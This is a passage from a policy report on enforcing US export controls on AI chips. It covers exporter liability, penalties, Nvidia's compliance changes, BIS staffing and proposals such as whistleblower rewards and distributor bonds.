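China objected at once. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman accused Washington of "long-arm jurisdiction", or applying its own laws to other countries' business. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the commerce ministry said that the restrictions departed from what the two countries' leaders had agreed, and it threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted.

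A Chinese law could make customer checks risky for foreign providers. Since 2021, the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law has let Chinese companies sue anyone who carries out another country's discriminatory measures against them. A Malaysian provider with an office in Shanghai could lose its supply of Nvidia chips if it serves a large Chinese customer without a licence, and could be sued in China if it refuses that customer.

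BIS has also warned host governments that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, stricter licensing or a lower status in the export control system. On 1 December, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, accepted the American rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The remote-access control applies wherever the operator is headquartered, because it depends on the location of the customer's headquarters. BIS can refuse chips to a non-American data centre in Johor without Malaysia's agreement, but without Malaysia's help, American officials will find it much harder to check what the operator tells them about its customers.

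## Do sellers, banks and governments have enough reason and means to look?

A careful customer check costs the seller money, and the seller can lose the order if the check finds a problem. Banks face more pressure to check than chip companies do. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "if this were a bank and they hadn't complied like this", regulators would already be inside Nvidia and many executives would lose their jobs (Ma, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says if Nvidia was a bank*).

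### What the law punishes

Regulators examine how well American banks check their customers and report suspicious payments. They can fine a bank for weak controls without proving that any customer committed a crime. In 2021, for example, FinCEN fined Capital One $390 million for having an inadequate anti-money-laundering programme and failing to file thousands of reports. Regulators can also stop a bank from growing or ban its executives from the industry.

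Most exporters have no duty to maintain such controls. BIS encourages compliance programmes and may reduce the penalty for a company with a good one, but it generally punishes unlawful transactions rather than weak controls. What the government must prove depends on the type of case.

| Standard | What the government must show | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The company made an export that needed a licence and had none, whatever it believed | A civil fine or a ban on exporting |
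| Knowledge | The company knew, or had reason to know, about a barred user or use | The same |
| Wilfulness | The defendant knew that the conduct was unlawful | A criminal conviction, with up to 20 years in prison |

Strict liability often falls on the front company rather than the original seller. For example, Lenovo sold to Hao Global inside the United States, and Hao Global's group then exported the chips. A seller in Lenovo's position would generally be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, what the customer planned to do. BIS can fine the front company, but a shell company may have no money left to pay.

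BIS guidance also tells exporters not to "self-blind", which means staying ignorant on purpose, for example by telling salespeople not to discuss the end user with customers. A company that does this is still liable, and BIS usually treats it as a reason for a larger penalty. A seller therefore can't ignore a warning sign such as an email from Shenzhen. But the same guidance says that an exporter who sees no red flags has no duty to verify what the customer says, so a seller may not have to check the customer's account with, say, the electricity company in Kuala Lumpur. For AI chips, the red flags of May 2025 and the due diligence duty of November 2026 have made it harder for sellers to use the lack of red flags as an excuse.

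### When checking pays

Suppose a server maker receives a $7.6 million order, the size of Earthmade's, and expects a 10 per cent profit. A thorough check costs $5,000 and always finds diversion. One such order in 50 is diverted, and a seller that supplies one has a 5 per cent chance of paying the maximum civil fine, twice the value of the goods. Apart from the order and the fine, these figures are invented. On average, for each order:

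- Cost of the check: $5,000
- Profit lost by refusing diverted orders: 0.02 × $760,000 = $15,200
- Fines avoided: 0.02 × 0.05 × $15.2 million = $15,200

The seller loses $5,000 by checking. If the chance of a fine doubles to 10 per cent, the fines avoided rise to $30,400, and the seller gains $10,200 by checking. The result depends much more on the lost sale than on the cost of the check.

A higher profit margin weakens the incentive to refuse. A company that keeps 75 per cent of the price, roughly Nvidia's gross margin, gives up $5.7 million when it refuses the order. Based on the fine alone, refusing a diverted order would be worthwhile only if the chance of the maximum fine were at least 37.5 per cent. This calculation understates the reasons to check, because the company also risks prison for employees, a ban on exporting and damage to its reputation. But in the American AI chip cases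 described so far, prosecutors have charged buyers, middlemen and a few insiders, and no chip designer or major server maker.

Some companies have refused very large orders anyway. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a $170 million order for 750 servers in October 2023, supposedly for buyers in Thailand. Prosecutors allege that 600 of the servers contained chips that needed a licence for China, and that one company's compliance controls stopped the deal. If its margin was 10 per cent, that company gave up $17 million in profit.

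### What exporters have paid

The two largest recent penalties show that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can make violations expensive, although neither case involved AI chips. Applied Materials, an American company, makes machines for chip factories. In 2020 BIS put one of the company's Chinese customers on the Entity List. Applied Materials then shipped ion implanters, which alter the electrical properties of silicon, to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and on to China without a licence. BIS's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) states that the goods were worth about $126 million and that the $252 million penalty was the legal maximum. The company also agreed to audits of its export compliance, and the compliance staff and senior executives responsible no longer work there.

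Applied Materials' compliance staff used a customs test to decide where a product was made, which was the wrong test under the export rules, as Miller & Chevalier explain. Applied Materials (2026) attributes the shipments to a "misunderstanding" of the regulations. No front company had deceived it, so the case gives exporters a strong reason to get legal advice but a weaker one to investigate a customer with convincing papers.

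The Cadence case is closer to chip diversion because the customer was a listed university using another name. The Justice Department's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025) counts at least 59 exports up to September 2020. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025) reports that Cadence agreed to forfeit $45 million in the criminal case. Forfeiture normally takes away the money made from a crime, so the sales were probably worth about that much.

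Penalties can also be very small. Supply Chain Dive reports that GlobalFoundries paid $500,000 in 2024 after shipping $17.1 million of wafers to a listed company's subsidiary. The table compares these cases with that of the French bank BNP Paribas, which pleaded guilty in 2014 to moving money for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba and received one of the largest sanctions penalties on a bank.

| Company | Value of goods or payments | Penalty and forfeiture | Share of value |
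|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | $126 million | $252 million | 200 per cent |
| Cadence | About $45 million | $140.6 million | About 310 per cent |
| GlobalFoundries | $17.1 million | $0.5 million | 3 per cent |
| BNP Paribas | At least $8.8 billion | $8.97 billion | About 100 per cent |

By this measure, the two large export penalties were harsher than BNP Paribas's. But a bank earns only a small fee on each payment, so BNP Paribas's penalty was far larger relative to its profit on the payments. The maximum civil fines for violating sanctions and export controls are almost the same. The bigger difference is that a bank can also face enforcement action for weak controls before anyone finds an unlawful payment.

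The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* puts civil and criminal penalties at about $324 million in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. However, Cadence alone accounts for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties. The penalties also come late. Cadence paid almost five years after its last sale to the customer, and an AI chip can lose much of its value in that time.

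### Nvidia's compliance changes

*NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reported in October that US officials had identified gaps in Nvidia's due diligence. Nvidia had defended its checks to Fortune in May, saying that its partners must comply strictly and that its due diligence had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers. It could support these claims by publishing how many orders it has refused and how many it has reported to BIS.

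On 6 December, Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had no evidence that Nvidia was breaking the law, according to Compliance Week's *Blanche defends Nvidia compliance program, blames third parties for chip diversion* (2026). A seller can obey the law and still miss a front company, so his statement doesn't show whether Nvidia's checks are good enough.

In May, Nvidia told shareholders that it had no chief compliance officer. Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia's interim CEO Colette Kress takes on export compliance*, points out that other executives and a board committee already oversaw trade compliance. On 17 November, Nvidia announced a new board committee, which has three directors, will meet at least quarterly and will work with outside experts.

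Nvidia first planned for its new chief compliance officer to report through a committee, but on 30 November it said the officer would report to Jensen Huang and the board, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns* (2026). If a customer comes under investigation, the officer may therefore have to question his own boss's dealings with it.

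Adrian Balfour, who runs an advisory firm, told Reuters that reporting to both is normal, and that what matters is who can hire and fire the officer and set their pay. This seems a better test than the officer's title. If only the board can dismiss the officer, and salespeople can't overrule a hold on a shipment, the post could make a real difference. John Busenbark, a management professor, expects the post to be "more ceremonial than substantive".

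### Money and staff at BIS

BIS's enforcement unit has grown since 2025, but from a small base. The figures below come from *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026), *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026) and *BIS head defends budget hike request* (Axios, 2025).

| | Fiscal year 2025 | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million |
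| Export enforcement officials abroad | 12 in June 2025 | 25 in July 2026 | 65 |

In the 2025 fiscal year, BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries. Officers stationed abroad made about 1,620 of them (88 per cent). If there were 12 officers, each averaged 135 checks, or nearly three a week, on goods ranging from aircraft parts to servers.

Thorough checks on AI servers would take much longer. In the earlier example, four two-person teams power up 58 servers in two days, which takes 16 staff days. If all 25 officials did nothing else for 220 working days a year, they could make about 340 such visits. With 65 officials, they could make about 890. BIS would still have to choose its targets carefully, or let outside auditors do part of the work.

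Only 54 of the 1,840 checks took place before BIS decided on a licence. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025, or about 565 for each of those 54 checks. The November 2026 requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries will add applications, and at the current rate officials can visit few of the buyers before deciding.

Kessler told Congress that his staff had "more cases and leads than they can handle". More money should help, but the GAO, the federal auditor, found that BIS still had no long-term plan for how many staff it needed, even though its funding had roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024.

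A bill in Congress would require at least 20 export control officers at American embassies and consulates. It last advanced in July 2025, according to congress.wiki (2025), and the House Rules Committee (2026) received an amendment on the same subject in June 2026. BIS now has more than 20 of these officers, so the bill would do more to prevent cuts than to add officers. Stationing more officers abroad is expensive, and their visits take up the time of honest companies.

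### When officials do not want to look

Extra staff achieve little if their superiors block cases. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) quotes a source saying that cases "died inside Commerce". Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) reports that the CBS investigation found that dozens of cases about Nvidia chips had virtually stopped in 2025 and frustrated investigators had begun passing them to the FBI.

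BIS reported 162 indictments in 2025, up from 112 in 2024, but the increase doesn't necessarily mean that it enforced AI chip controls more. The figures cover all kinds of exports, and many of the indictments probably came from earlier investigations, because complex cases take years. A better measure of enforcement would be how many AI chip cases BIS opened, closed and passed to prosecutors each year.

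Bessent has also blamed the Commerce Department for not putting Megaspeed on the Entity List. Catalini and Rugaber (2026), in *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, report that he said the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted the listing for months. Commerce did not immediately respond to the reporters' questions. The department has to promote American exports as well as restrict some of them, which gives its leaders a reason to listen to a large exporter.

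Official approval can also remove a company's reason for caution. *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales* (Appel, 2026) reports a House committee's finding that Nvidia had sold at least 879,000 chips to companies linked to the Chinese military after Commerce approved the sales. Fines for unlicensed exports would not have discouraged these approved sales.

### Higher fines and more time

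David Peters, the head of export enforcement at BIS, told Congress in February 2026 that fines were too low to deter violations. The maximum fine is about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. He contrasted this with the maximum of about $1.2 million under the rules for arms exports. But raising the fixed amount to $1.2 million would change the maximum only for transactions worth less than $600,000, about the price of two H100 servers. To deter violations on larger orders, Congress would have to allow fines of more than twice the transaction's value, or BIS would have to catch more violations.

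Peters has also backed extending the time limit for bringing cases from five years to ten, according to Mondaq's *More guards, no guides*. Congress already made that change for most financial sanctions in 2024. The longer limit would help investigators pursue resales they discover late, but honest exporters would have to keep records for longer and defend decisions made by people who may have left the company.

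### Paying whistleblowers

Warehouse workers, shipping clerks and data centre engineers can see things that a bank or supplier can't. An anonymous tip started Singapore's server fraud investigation, for example. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would pay people who report export violations 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines. For a fine the size of Applied Materials', the person who reported it would receive $25 million to $76 million.

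The same formula would work badly against a front company. BIS may collect nothing from a shell company with an empty bank account, in which case the worker who reported it gets nothing. Paying a share of the value of seized chips would be a better incentive. Even 5 per cent of $50 million in recovered servers would be $2.5 million.

Rewards would also attract weak and malicious tips, which BIS has too few people to check. Rewards might encourage an employee to let a violation grow before reporting it, because the reward would grow too. BIS could reduce both problems by requiring specific evidence, such as serial numbers or shipping papers, and paying less to people who delay.

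### Making sellers check their resellers

FDD wants Congress to pass stronger due diligence laws. One version would require a chip designer or server maker to confirm who the final customer is when it sells through a distributor. This would give companies further up the supply chain information they now lack, and sellers could no longer benefit from not asking.

A $5,000 check would add less than 0.1 per cent to the cost of a $7.6 million order but nearly 2 per cent to the cost of one $281,000 server, which a small university would notice. To spare small buyers, the duty to check could apply only above a certain number of chips, although smugglers might then split their orders. Distributors also don't want to give suppliers their customer lists, because the suppliers could start selling to those customers directly. An outside auditor could hold the names instead.

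A distributor could instead post a bond, as importers already do to guarantee they will pay customs duties. If it could not account for the chips later, it would lose the money. An insurer that guarantees the bond would have its own reason to investigate the distributor. A bond for the full $7.6 million order would cost $152,000 a year at a 2 per cent annual fee, and a small distributor with little credit might not get one at all.

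The bond also has to be larger than the profit from smuggling. If a server sells in China for $100,000 more than its normal price, a smuggler can forfeit a $50,000 bond and still profit. Certification costs honest distributors less than a bond does, but it also penalizes dishonest ones less.

### Sharing records

BIS could improve its records fairly cheaply by requiring exporters of advanced chips to name the payer as well as the recipient on the export declaration. It could then look for mismatches like the alleged one at ALX, and ask FinCEN about the payer. A smuggler could lie, but bank records would later expose the lie. Limiting the requirement to these chips would avoid adding a field to millions of declarations for ordinary goods.

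Sharing records with allies is harder. The Bureau of Industry and Security reports that US trade agreements commit several countries to align with US export controls and cooperate on enforcement. But Malaysia may hesitate to hand over records that could lead the United States to restrict Malaysian data centres, and companies may fear that their prices and customer names will leak. Customs agencies could start by exchanging only serial numbers and the dates when servers entered or left a country.

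According to Gerut, the 2025 report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a more drastic step: combining BIS, OFAC, the Pentagon's technology security agency and others in a single body. The same investigators could then see payment, licensing and intelligence records, but the merger could disrupt the agencies' work for years. It would also give one official more power to block a case. If the CBS account is right, Commerce investigators could continue their cases only because the FBI was a separate agency.
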